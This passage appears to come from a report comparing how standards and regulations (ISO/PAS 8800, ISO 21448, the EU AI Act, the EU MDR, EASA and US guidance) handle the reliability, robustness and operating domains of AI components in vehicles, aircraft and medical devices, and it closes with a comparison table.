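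ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI components in road vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue that the evidence is sufficient and monitor the component in use. They also set their own numerical limits, because an acceptable error rate for pedestrian detection, for example, depends on the rest of the vehicle.

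These standards are voluntary in themselves, as is SAE International's J3321, published in March 2026. A manufacturer can follow ISO 21448 and still need approval under the law of each country where it sells cars. The standard's main contribution is to require an argument about unknown hazards inside the ODD, whereas the medical texts rely more on representative test data and monitoring after release. The manufacturer still decides how much searching for these hazards is enough, and an assessor has to judge that decision.

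### The regimes compared

| Regime | Operating conditions | Reliability inside them | Robustness evidence | Inputs outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft guidance on AI devices (non-binding) | Intended use, setting and compatible equipment | Performance with confidence intervals; no general limit | Results by site, patient group and equipment | Risk analysis of user error; monitoring for data drift |
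| EU Medical Device Regulation (binding) | Intended purpose and patients | Clinical evidence that the manufacturer justifies; no failure rate | Reliability required; no perturbations or permitted drop named | Foreseeable misuse; follow-up after release |
| EU AI Act (binding; high-risk duties apply later) | Intended purpose | Declared accuracy; thresholds set before testing | "Robustness" without specific perturbations or limits, though some attacks are named | Foreseeable misuse and circumstances that reduce performance |
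| EASA concept paper (non-binding) | Separate domains for the system and learned component | Bounds on generalisation, within system safety targets | Broad, including edge cases, outliers and attacks | Detection of inputs beyond the ODD |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | ODD and driving scenarios | Acceptance criteria that the manufacturer justifies | Tests of known weaknesses and triggering conditions | Foreseeable misuse; a search for unknown hazards, mainly inside the ODD |
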